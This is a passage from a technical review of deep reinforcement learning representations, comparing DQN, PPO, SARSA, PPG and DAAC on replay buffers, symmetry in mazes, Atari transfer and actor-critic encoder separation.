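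Beylier and colleagues also kept the network design fixed, so it cannot explain the differences they found between algorithms such as DQN and PPO. Design alone can change what becomes relevant in Breakout, as Lapuschkin and colleagues found when they trained DQN with three designs. With two convolutional layers instead of three, relevance on the ball and paddle rose about five checkpoints later, but relevance on the tunnel eventually went higher. With three convolutional layers but one fully connected layer instead of two, relevance on the ball and paddle rose very early, but the agent never developed a focus on the tunnel and returned only about three balls out of four.

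### Shrinking the replay buffer

Beylier and colleagues varied the size of the replay buffer in Breakout to find out why the value-based agents relied on the bricks. They trained three agents with each buffer size (100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps). At the usual four frames per step and 60 frames per second, 100 steps is about seven seconds of play in one copy of the game, and 100,000 steps is nearly two hours.

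Smaller replay buffers reduced the bricks' share of DQN's attention from about 60% to about 25%, close to the level in A2C and PPO. The agents also became more robust to recoloured bricks. QR-DQN showed smaller changes in the same direction.

DQN's loss was the same squared value error at every buffer size, so training on value errors is not enough to produce a brick share of 60%. The stored experience must contribute. The result also strengthens the connection between attention and behaviour, because attention to the bricks and fragility both fell within one algorithm. In the main comparison, the two groups of algorithms differed in many ways besides their brick shares, and any of those differences could have caused the collapse.

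Buffer size changes how old the stored steps are and how much they vary. It doesn't change how often each step is reused, so reuse probably isn't the cause. DQN drew 32 stored steps for every four new ones, so on average it used each step eight times whatever the size of the buffer. A buffer of 100 steps covers about seven seconds of play, in which the wall loses only a few bricks, so all its screens show nearly the same wall. The network can then reduce its current errors without telling full walls from emptier ones. A buffer of 100,000 steps contains walls at every stage, and the value loss pushes the encoder to distinguish them.

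But variety alone doesn't explain the difference between the families. Once their 100 copies of the game have reached different points, A2C and PPO also train on walls at many stages at once, and their critics have to predict value from those walls. Yet their brick shares stayed near 20%. The age of the data may matter too, since a large buffer contains play by much earlier versions of the agent.

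The experiment used only three agents per buffer size, so the weaker effect in QR-DQN could partly be chance. A very small buffer can also harm learning, because the steps in each batch are so similar. A low-scoring agent has fewer skills for the new colour to disrupt, as with the noise tests in the Atari Zoo, so gains in robustness are most meaningful when the agents being compared have similar scores.

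Lapuschkin and colleagues had also varied DQN's buffer, using 50,000, 1 million and 5 million steps. With the smallest buffer, relevance on the tunnel began to rise earlier but more gradually, and stayed less concentrated. With the largest, it rose later and more abruptly, and ended higher. They attribute the delay to large buffers keeping clumsy early games for a long time, and the weaker focus to small buffers holding too little late-game play. In both studies, relevance in the area of the wall was higher with larger buffers.

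Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted relevance on the tunnel as a sign of an advanced strategy, while Beylier and colleagues interpreted relevance on the bricks as a weakness. Both interpretations can be true of the same agent, since planning a tunnel requires information about the wall, and an agent that uses this information may fail when the wall changes colour. But Lapuschkin and colleagues did not alter the wall in their 2019 study to test their interpretation.

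Lapuschkin and colleagues did record a failure that may be related. When they turned off random actions, a trained DQN agent lost a ball late in a game and never launched the next one. It kept choosing "right" with its paddle already half hidden at the edge of the screen, so the image never changed and the agent kept making the same choice. The agent could launch a ball early in a game, when the wall was nearly full. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training data from nearly cleared walls, which would mean that the agent's choice depended on the bricks even when they were irrelevant to launching a ball. The paddle's unusual position may also have caused the failure, because the agent stalled only when the paddle was well away from the centre.

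To separate the effects of the value loss from those of old data, researchers need a value-based agent that learns only from its own recent play, but with enough variety in each batch to learn well. Researchers later included such an agent as a control in a maze, where they could also work out exactly which states have the same value and which require the same action.

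## What DQN and PPO treat as the same state in a maze

In June 2026, three researchers compared DQN and PPO in a maze small enough that they could work out the best move from every square. They gave both agents identical encoders, trained them until they solved the maze optimally, and then compared the vectors each encoder produced for different squares.

DQN's encoder gave similar vectors to squares that are equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, while PPO's gave similar vectors to squares with the same best move. The researchers attribute this difference to the loss each algorithm minimises. They also trained a value-based agent without a replay buffer to check that the age of the data didn't cause it.

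### When two states are equivalent

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of a task like this. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward $R(s,a)$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state, and the discount factor. An MDP homomorphism maps one task onto another, usually smaller, task that works the same way. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a map $\sigma$ from states to states of the smaller task, together with a map $\alpha_s$ for each state $s$ that translates the actions available there. Corresponding actions must earn the same reward and lead to corresponding states with the same probability:

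$$R(s,a) = \bar R\big(\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a)\big), \qquad \sum_{s'':\,\sigma(s'')=\bar s} P(s''|s,a) = \bar P\big(\bar s\,|\,\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a)\big)$$

The bars mark the smaller task. Two states are homomorphic if $\sigma$ sends them to the same state.

The researchers' example is a two-by-two grid in which the agent earns a reward only for reaching the top-right square. We assume that a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. Reflecting the grid in the diagonal from bottom left to top right swaps the top-left and bottom-right squares, as well as the actions "up" with "right" and "down" with "left".

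| Move from bottom right | Result | Mirrored move from top left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Goal | Right | Goal |
| Right | No movement | Up | No movement |
| Down | No movement | Left | No movement |
| Left | Bottom left | Down | Bottom left |

From the bottom-left square, "up" leads to the top left and "right" leads to the bottom right, which are mirror images, while "down" and "left" both run into walls. The reflection therefore preserves every reward and transition. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, write this condition for any symmetry $g$ as

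$$R(s,a) = R(gs,ga), \qquad P(s'|s,a) = P(gs'|gs,ga)$$

The smaller task has three states: the bottom-left corner, a square next to the goal, and the goal. Solving it also solves the full grid. The full grid has 12 combinations of square and move, not counting the goal, and the reflection reduces these to 6. According to *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025), when Q-learning uses the symmetry, the amount of experience it needs depends on the smaller number.

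With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an illustrative discount factor of 0.9, the correct action values are:

| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Bottom right | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Top left | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The homomorphic squares, bottom right and top left, have the same state value, but their action values are in a different order. A DQN agent that solves the grid can therefore give them similar vectors but not identical ones. If the vectors were identical, its best predictions would be the averages, 0.95 for both "up" and "right", and the agent couldn't use them to choose a direction.

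Same-action symmetry groups states by their best action and ignores their value. The bottom-left and bottom-right squares are equivalent because "up" is a best move from both, though in the bottom-left square it ties with "right". An actor could give them the same vector and still play perfectly, although one is worth 0.90 and the other 1.00. The two Breakout screens with different numbers of bricks were equivalent in the same way.

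### Comparing vectors with representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, describes a network by how similar its responses to different inputs are. The researchers recorded the vector $z_i$ that a layer produced for every square $i$, subtracted the average vector $\bar z$, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{(z_i-\bar z)\cdot(z_j-\bar z)}{\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert\,\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert}$$

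The result is 1 if the vectors differ from the average in the same direction and −1 if they differ from it in opposite directions. Without subtracting the average, nearly every pair would seem similar, because many layers output only zeros and positive numbers. The researchers then compared the mean $c_{ij}$ over homomorphic pairs, and the mean over pairs with the same best move, with the mean over all pairs.

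### What the encoders grouped together

The maze is a tree of corridors with six levels of branches, based on one other researchers built for mice. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and an episode ended after 200 steps if it hadn't arrived. DQN and PPO each had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units, and they trained with the same learning rate. Using the same rate avoids one uncertainty in the Breakout comparison, where the value-based agents had lower learning rates. PPO's actor and critic shared the encoder. DQN had a replay buffer of 50,000 steps.

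In DQN's fully connected layers, homomorphic squares were represented more similarly than average, especially in the deeper branches of the maze. Squares with the same best move were about as similar as any others. PPO showed the opposite pattern, grouping squares by best move, and this grouping continued into the separate layers of both the actor and the critic. During training, similarity first rose for many kinds of pairs in both agents, but it lasted only for the kind typical of each algorithm. These patterns formed before the agents reached their best performance.

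Of all pairs of squares, 2.4% are homomorphic and 30% share a best move. Of the homomorphic pairs, 62% also share a best move, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are homomorphic.

The similarity of PPO's homomorphic pairs was close to the overall average, which is puzzling given this overlap. Homomorphic pairs share a best move about twice as often as other pairs do, so they should be more alike than average if PPO's vectors depended only on the best move. For example, if pairs with the same best move had a similarity of 0.4 and the rest had −0.1, the average would be 0.05 over all pairs and 0.21 over homomorphic pairs.

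Location might explain this. Neighbouring squares in a corridor usually share a best move and look almost the same in the image, whereas homomorphic squares can be in distant branches. To find out whether PPO ignores the symmetry or location hides it, one could compare homomorphic and non-homomorphic pairs of squares that share a best move and are similar distances apart.

### Symmetry or equal value

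The researchers describe DQN's representations as invariant to the maze's symmetries. A simpler explanation is that the representations reflect each square's value. Homomorphic squares in this maze also have equal value, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Three squares in an invented maze show how much value alone could determine which states an agent treats as the same. Squares A and B are both 10 moves from the goal, but the best move is "up" from A and "right" from B. Square C is 50 moves away, and its best move is also "up". With a discount factor of 0.99, A's action values range from 0.895 to 0.914 and C's from 0.599 to 0.611. The table shows the results of applying the similarity formula directly to the correct action values and to the action probabilities of a perfect actor. The calculation assumes that action values average 0.75 over the maze and that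 each move is best equally often.

| Pair | In common | Similarity of action values | Similarity of action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | State value | 0.998 | −0.33 |
| A and C | Best move | −0.997 | 1 |

The action values of A and B look almost identical because they depend far more on the distance to the goal than on the choice of move. These values have the same pattern as the trained encoders, and they would be nearly the same for any two squares 10 moves from the goal, even if no symmetry connected them.

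A network can also fit state values without representing any symmetry. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues point out in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a single feature, the state value itself, is enough to predict a policy's state values perfectly. They consider this a poor representation because it is useless for anything else. DQN needs more than this feature because it also has to rank the moves, but its loss doesn't require the other features to follow the symmetry.

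Comparing squares that have equal value but aren't homomorphic would help tell the explanations apart. For example, one square might be in a dead end and another at a junction, both 10 moves from the goal. If DQN's vectors for such squares were as similar as its vectors for homomorphic squares, value would be the better explanation.

The researchers suggest another test, which is to look for a single matrix $W$ that turns the vector for any square into the vector for its mirror image:

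$$z(gs) \approx W\,z(s)$$

If one matrix worked for the whole maze, including the information about which move is best, the encoder would have learned how the reflection changes the moves, which it wouldn't learn from equal values alone.

### Mirror images in CartPole and Pong

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The DQN and PPO networks for this task had two fully connected layers, and PPO's actor and critic were entirely separate. The researchers sampled 500 states and compared each with its mirror image. Both algorithms gave similar vectors to states where the agent chose the same action and dissimilar vectors to states where it chose opposite actions. Only DQN gave mirrored states more similar vectors than it gave random pairs.

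The CartPole results therefore don't show that DQN ignores the action, as the maze results seemed to. But CartPole is a stricter test of the mirror effect. Mirrored states normally require opposite pushes, so a shared action can't explain why DQN's vectors for them are similar, although equal value still can.

For Pong, the researchers used DQN and PPO agents that others had trained, and flipped screens top to bottom. A screen and its flipped version had slightly more similar vectors than random pairs did in DQN, but not in PPO. PPO's vectors for two screens were more similar when it chose the same action for both, but only in the last layers and most clearly in the actor. Similarity this close to the output is weak evidence about the encoder, because any actor has to produce similar outputs when it prefers the same action. The researchers think convolutional layers may be poor at representing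 a symmetry of the whole screen because each unit responds to a small area.

Unlike the maze, these games also have no exact solutions available. The researchers picked the symmetries by hand and grouped states by the action the agent chose, since they didn't know the best action.

Exact symmetry is rare outside such small tasks, and wrongly assuming it can cause large errors in action values. Chang and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that blocks a move in one place but not in the rotated one. They prove that if treating the task as symmetric causes an error of at most $\delta$ in one step, the optimal action values can be wrong by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

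### Moving from one Atari game to another

The researchers expected DQN to transfer better than PPO between games that share a reflection symmetry. They trained agents on one game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another for up to 20 million steps in total. The table gives average returns from three random seeds at the end of training, without and with training on the earlier game.

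| First game | Second game | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 4.34 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 4.34 → 4.73 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 13.18 → 13.33 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 13.18 → 11.79 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 21.65 → 4.15 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
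| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 21.65 → 20.15 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

The 4.15 for QR-DQN in Space Invaders is probably a mistake. The researchers list a gain of 0.84 for that row, which would make the second number about 22.49, and 4.15 is also DQN's score in Breakout without pretraining.

Pretraining helped DQN in five of the six cases and PPO in one, although one of DQN's gains was only 0.02. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between runs. DQN gained 0.75 in Breakout, for instance, where the two scores had standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4. DQN also had the largest drop, losing half its Pong score after training on Space Invaders.

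The researchers attribute that drop to the games' different directions of symmetry, left to right in Space Invaders and top to bottom in Pong. However, the direction also changes between Breakout and Pong, and between Pong and Space Invaders, and DQN's score rose slightly in all those cases. When the direction stayed the same, DQN gained 1.30 in one case and almost nothing in the other. So the results don't closely track the direction of symmetry. In another test, which used one seed and trained agents for 200 million steps on the first game, transfer was neutral or harmful, possibly because long training makes networks worse at learning new tasks.

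The researchers also trained agents on rotated screens and found that DQN's performance held up better than PPO's. This test shows how well each algorithm learns from rotated screens, not whether an agent trained on normal screens can handle rotated ones.

They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. To test whether one causes the other, they propose training PPO with an extra loss that makes its vectors for symmetric states similar. There is some evidence that grouping states by action can help transfer instead. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023) reports that adding an objective that groups states this way, combined with freezing the early layers, helped pretrained encoders adapt to new tasks.

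The researchers also gave a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, written descriptions of a smaller maze with 15 junctions and asked it to find the way to a goal. Its internal vectors were similar for positions with the same best move, whichever description it was given. Its vectors for homomorphic positions were also similar beyond what depth in the maze explained, but mainly when the description was a tree drawn in text characters. The model wasn't trained on the maze, so this result isn't evidence about the difference between DQN and PPO.

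### Is it the loss or the data?

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data's age, the researchers trained an agent with deep SARSA, a value-based algorithm that learns on-policy. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, and its one-step target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a';\theta)$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. DQN would use the action with the highest predicted value. The three algorithms trained on a smaller maze with four levels, starting from random squares.

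The SARSA agent's vectors resembled DQN's. In both agents, the vectors for homomorphic squares were more similar than average, which was not the case in PPO. Vectors for squares with the same best move were moderately similar in DQN and SARSA, and more similar in PPO. The researchers conclude that DQN groups squares as it does mainly because of its value-based loss.

This conclusion is weakened by a possible difference in training: the researchers gave SARSA an extra reward for getting closer to the goal, to help it learn, but don't mention giving it to DQN or PPO. They used potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is here based on the distance to the goal. This leaves the best moves unchanged but shifts every correct action value in state $s$ by $-\Phi(s)$. The SARSA agent therefore had to predict values that directly included the distance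 to the goal, which is the same for homomorphic squares. If only SARSA had the extra reward, that could be why its vectors grouped these squares. Training PPO with the same reward, or SARSA without it, would show whether the reward caused the grouping.

The value loss also can't be the whole explanation, because PPO has one too. PPO's critic only has to predict state values, which are equal for homomorphic squares, so its loss does even less than DQN's to make the shared encoder separate them. The policy loss may have affected the encoder more than the critic's loss did. With a maximum reward of 1, errors in predicted value are small, while many versions of PPO rescale the advantages to a standard size, which keeps the policy gradient large. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines separate encoders for the actor and the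 critic, which stop the two losses from competing to shape the same encoder.

The SARSA result points to the loss, while the Breakout experiment points to the data, since Beylier and colleagues reduced DQN's attention to the bricks by shrinking its replay buffer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the maze study measured whether certain pairs of states have similar vectors, while the Breakout study measured how much of the saliency falls on one object. An encoder could group states by value while its saliency on any particular object rises or falls.

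Both results could also be explained if a value loss shapes the encoder only when the data contain a wide range of values. The SARSA agent had no replay buffer, but its random starting squares gave it experience of the whole maze. A DQN agent in Breakout with a very small buffer lacked this variety. The researchers could test this explanation in their maze by giving DQN a very small buffer and a fixed starting square. If it is right, the encoder's representations of homomorphic squares should become less similar.

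SARSA and PPO both learned from recent play, but they didn't learn from the same data. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) describes how each update to a policy also changes the data it trains on next. The comparison of DQN and PPO in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) has the same problem. The paper extracted decision rules from agents trained on a game like Pac-Man. Both sets of rules often included ghosts, but PPO's rarely included whether a ghost was scared and therefore harmless. PPO agents often ran into dangerous ghosts. The rules describe a real difference in feature reliance, but each agent learned from its own games, so the difference may come partly from the data rather than the algorithm.

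Training on fixed data avoids this problem. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024), a network learned to copy an expert controller from recorded examples of a simple task with three possible actions. Its vectors formed three clusters, one for each action. Learning to choose actions can thus group states by action even when the learner doesn't influence the data, though this network learned by imitation, not from reward. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (2021) compared eight networks of identical design, trained on the same family of images for different purposes, and found that the one trained by reinforcement learning had distinctive representations. The study did not compare value-based agents with policy-gradient ones.

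How an agent collects data can also change its encoder, even when the loss stays the same. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten Atari games with five seeds each. They compared batches of 1,024 steps collected from either 128 copies of a game running for 8 steps each or 8 copies running for 128 steps each. The batches from 128 copies covered more of the game, and agents trained on them scored better. Adding more copies also raised the number of directions in which the encoder's vectors effectively varied. Mayor and colleagues didn't measure which features the agents relied on.

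They also studied PQN, a value-based algorithm that learns from many parallel games without a replay buffer, and suggest that its loss explains why it behaves differently from PPO. PQN could provide the same test in Breakout that SARSA provided in the maze. If PQN agents trained on 100 parallel games focused about 60% of their attention on the bricks, as DQN did with its usual buffer, then a value loss with fresh, varied data would be enough to produce the effect. A share near 20%, as in PPO, would suggest that the old data in DQN's buffer are necessary.

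## What the actor and the critic each extract from the image

In the maze, PPO's encoder grouped squares by their best move, even though the critic's value-prediction loss also trained that encoder. When an actor and a critic share an encoder, it is hard to tell which loss produced a given feature. If they have separate encoders, the policy loss shapes the actor's and the value loss shapes the critic's, so researchers can compare the two.

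In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared the actor's and critic's encoders in three on-policy algorithms. They used games with computer-generated levels, where an agent can score well in training either by learning to play or by memorising the levels. They found that the actor's encoder tended to hold information that helps choose actions in any level, while the critic's held more information about which level the agent was in.

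### Two levels that need the same action

Two invented levels, modelled on those in Ninja, show why the actor's and critic's encoders might differ. Both start with the same scene, except that the background is black in level A and blue in level B. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.99. Moving left first wastes two steps, one to go left and one to come back.

| | Level A (black) | Level B (blue) |
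|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal | 20 | 60 |
| Best action | Right | Right |
| State value | 8.18 | 5.47 |
| Value of moving left first | 8.02 | 5.36 |
| Advantage of moving left | −0.16 | −0.11 |

As with the two Breakout screens, a critic whose encoder ignored the difference between the images would get both values wrong, in this case by 1.35. An encoder that ignored the background when predicting the advantage of moving left would make an error about 50 times smaller.

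With 200 training levels, the value loss pushes a shared encoder to recognise many levels by their backgrounds and layouts. The actor then receives vectors that identify the level, so it can learn "in level A, jump after 12 steps" as easily as "jump when there is a gap". Both rules work in training, but only the second works in a new level. The actor's output layer could ignore the level's identity, but the policy loss doesn't require it to.

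Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorisation in PPO. In one level of Ninja, an agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost steadily as it approached the goal, although single screens often don't show how far away the goal is. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't follow this pattern. In two other games, agents trained on more levels made larger value errors but scored better on new levels. Training on more levels could cause both the larger errors and the better scores, so this correlation doesn't prove that accurate value prediction harms generalisation.

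The size of the effect also depends on the discount factor. Garcin and colleagues used 0.999, which would give the two invented levels values of 9.80 and 9.42. With that discount factor, the value depends much more on whether the agent reaches the goal than on how long it takes.

### Earlier ways of separating policy and value learning

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, proposed training the policy and the value prediction at different times. Their algorithm, PPG, has one network for the policy and another for the value. It trains both much as PPO does for 32 rounds, storing the screens and value targets. It then runs an auxiliary phase, in which an extra output on the policy network learns to predict value from all the stored data:

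$$L^{joint} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - V_t^{targ})^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[KL[\pi_{old}(\cdot|s_t),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)]\big]$$

The first term trains the policy network's encoder on value errors, a step called value distillation. The second penalises changes to the action probabilities, so the encoder can learn new features without changing the policy much. Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and found that it learned faster than PPO in nearly all of them. One pass over each batch was about enough for the policy, but value prediction benefited from more.

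Raileanu and Fergus kept value errors out of the policy network altogether. Their algorithm, DAAC, also has two networks, but the policy network's extra output predicts the advantage of the action taken. Written as a loss, its objective is

$$L(\theta) = L^{CLIP}(\theta) + \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat{A}_t)^2\big] - \alpha_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[S[\pi](s_t)\big]$$

where $A_\theta$ is the predicted advantage and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_s$ are fixed weights. A second version, IDAAC, adds a small network that tries to tell from two screens' vectors which screen came first in an episode. The encoder trains to make that impossible, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level remains.

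Each algorithm was trained on 200 levels per Procgen game and tested on the full range of levels. The table gives average scores over ten runs, as percentages of PPO's average.

| Algorithm | When value errors train the policy's encoder | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | In every update | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | In separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Never | 131.0 | 162.3 |
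| IDAAC | Never | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC did better than PPG on the test levels, as expected from the memorisation argument. The standard deviations were about 6 points, so IDAAC's lead over DAAC is too small to show that the extra network helped.

A more direct test changed only the policy network's extra output, so that it predicted value instead of advantage. In four games with five runs each, this version did worse on test levels than the original DAAC. It kept the separate value network, so DAAC's better test performance doesn't come only from a more accurate critic.

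### Measuring what an encoder keeps

Garcin and colleagues studied PPO, PPG and DCPG, a variant of PPG with delayed value targets from Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each algorithm on Procgen with a shared encoder and with separate ones, using 200 levels per game and 25 million steps. They then used mutual information to measure how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

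$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between two quantities is zero if they are unrelated. If all 200 levels are equally common, a vector that always identifies the level carries $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits of information about it. The researchers estimated mutual information from the distances between neighbouring vectors, using 4,096 steps sampled from each trained agent's play.

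In the table, $Z$ and $Z'$ are an encoder's vectors for two successive screens, $L$ is the level, $V$ is the discounted return that followed, and $A$ is the action taken between the screens. The percentages compare PPO's separate encoders with its shared one.

| Measure | What a high value means | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | The vector identifies the training level | −20% | +35% |
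| $I(Z;V)$ | The vector predicts the return | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Two successive vectors show which action the agent took | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Successive vectors are recognisable as a pair | −96% | +324% |

The researchers explain the last two rows with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. An actor needs only two vectors, one for "accept" and one for "reject". These identify the action but don't help predict the next vector, because each part's condition doesn't depend on the previous part's. A critic needs the number of parts left. That number falls by one each time, so successive vectors are closely related, but it doesn't indicate whether the current part is defective.

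They conclude that a shared encoder generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. This follows partly from their definition of an optimal encoder, which must use as few distinct vectors as possible. A real encoder with enough capacity can store both the part's condition and the number of parts left. Capacity doesn't seem to be the main problem in Procgen, because PPO with separate encoders scored better than a shared-encoder version with four times as many parameters.

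### Level-specific and level-invariant information

Information about value can be useful in every level or only in levels the agent has seen. For any quantity $Y$, such as value, Garcin and colleagues split what the encoder keeps into two parts:

$$I(Z;Y) = \underbrace{I(Z;Y|L)}_{\text{level-invariant}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L|Y)}_{\text{level-specific}}$$

The level-invariant part is the information the vector adds about $Y$ once the level is known. On the opening screens of levels A and B, the level already determines the value, so all the information the background carries about value is level-specific. If the goal is visible, its distance from the player helps predict value within any level, so that information is level-invariant.

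The researchers also derive a limit on how much worse an agent can do on new levels than on its training levels:

$$\text{gap in return} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $Z_A$ is the actor's vector and $D$ is at least twice the largest possible absolute state value. Because of the square root, the 20% reduction in the actor's level information lowers this limit by only about 11%. The actual gap may be well below the limit, so the formula doesn't predict how much an agent will improve.

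Separate and shared agents also play differently, so their screens may contain different amounts of information. To allow for this, Garcin and colleagues divided the information in the vectors by the information in the screens:

| Share of available information kept by PPO | Shared encoder | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the level | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| About value | 89.3% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
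| About the action taken | – | 99.9% | 85.6% |

The actor and the critic differ most in how much level information they keep. The difference is smaller in PPG and DCPG than in PPO, because their actor encoders also learn from value errors. In PPG, the actor kept 75.5% and the critic 81.6%, and in DCPG, the actor kept 76.4% and the critic 81.7%. PPG's separate actor encoder kept more level information than the shared encoder, which kept 70.0%. So separating the encoders clearly reduced the actor's level information only in PPO.

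Even in PPO, the number of training passes changed along with the encoders. The shared network trained for three passes over each batch, while the separate actor trained for one and the separate critic for nine. More passes over the same levels give an encoder more opportunity to memorise them, so the different numbers of passes could explain part of both changes. But the researchers report the same kind of specialisation in four control tasks where each network made one pass, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

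### Adding objectives to the actor

Garcin and colleagues then added training objectives to the actor's encoder. MICo arranges vectors so that the distance between them reflects differences in value. Dynamics prediction trains the encoder to capture how actions change the screen. They also tried advantage prediction, as in DAAC, and data augmentation, which alters the training images. The table shows how much of the available level information the actor kept.

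| Objective added to the actor | PPO | PPG | DCPG | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 75.5% | 76.4% | – |
| MICo | 84.7% | 85.8% | 74.3% | Generally worse |
| Dynamics prediction | 61.3% | 71.2% | 69.9% | Tended to improve in PPG and DCPG |
| Advantage prediction | 53.2% | 63.3% | – | No noticeable change |
| Data augmentation | 54.3% | 74.9% | 76.7% | Better in all three |

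The amount of level information in the actor's encoder does not reliably predict how well an agent will play. Two results fit the memorisation argument. MICo increased level information in PPO and PPG, and scores generally fell. Dynamics prediction reduced level information only in the two algorithms it helped. But advantage prediction produced the largest drop in level information, from 75.5% to 63.3% in PPG, without noticeably changing scores, and data augmentation raised scores while barely changing level information.

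PPG's auxiliary phase trains the policy's encoder on value errors, so its success seems to contradict the case against doing so. Garcin and colleagues tested whether the variety of the data explains this. They kept the number of updates the same and changed how much stored data each auxiliary phase used. Scores and value information rose only when the data were plentiful and varied, while the increase in level information came mainly from the extra updates. They infer that the encoder learns facts about value that hold in every level when it trains on varied data, and suggest that this matters more than whether the auxiliary objective concerns value, dynamics or something else.

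### How the critic changes what the actor sees

When PPO's actor and critic have separate encoders, the value error isn't used to train the actor's encoder, yet that encoder held 37% more information about value than the shared encoder did. The critic can still influence the actor through the advantage estimates, which depend on the critic's predictions. Those estimates change the policy, and the policy determines which screens the agent visits.

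Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic might steer the agent towards screens that contain more information about value, or the advantage estimates might train the actor's encoder to extract more of it from any screen. The results support the first explanation. After separation, the screens contained more information about value, but the share that the actor's encoder kept hardly changed (89.3% before and 90.1% after).

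Better play could also have made returns easier to predict from the screens, since PPO with separate encoders scored higher. But when adding MICo to PPO's critic lowered scores, the screens still contained more value information in most cases, so better play isn't the only cause.

The second explanation may still be right about level information. When the researchers added MICo to PPO's critic, the share of level information that the actor kept rose from 52.3% to 60.4%. The policy doesn't choose which level it plays, and the amount of level information in the screens stayed about the same, so the actor's encoder must have extracted more of it. However, this is one result among many comparisons.

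Objectives for the actor and the critic can also interact. In PPO, training the actor to predict advantages made little difference to scores, and applying MICo to the critic lowered them, but using both raised scores sharply. With both, the screens contained less information about value, so the actor's objective may have cancelled the critic's influence on the data.

### The case for sharing an encoder

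Sharing an encoder between the actor and critic saves memory and computation, and features learned for one can help the other. Policy gradients are noisy, especially with image inputs, while value errors provide a steadier signal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features can predict value well but be poor for improving the policy, and if the actor's loss dominates, the critic can be inaccurate.

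Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing a network between the policy and the value function was critical in Procgen. When they gave PPO two separate networks and no auxiliary phase, it learned much more slowly, and Raileanu and Fergus note that it made no visible progress on many games. They concluded that a separate policy network needs a substitute for the training signal from value errors, so in DAAC the policy network also predicts advantages.

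Garcin and colleagues cite the PPG and DAAC papers as evidence that full separation helps, but those papers support this for the complete algorithms, not for PPO with two networks. Garcin and colleagues' own PPO with separate networks outperformed the shared version without an extra objective. This may be because it trained the actor for one pass over the data and the critic for nine, since Cobbe and colleagues had already found that value prediction benefits from more passes than the policy does.

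Cobbe and colleagues also tested a single-network version of PPG that blocked value gradients from the shared layers except during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version. One encoder can therefore serve both the actor and the critic if the value loss trains it in a separate phase and on more varied data, which weakens the argument that they need different encoders.

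### Why PPO's encoder in the maze followed the actor

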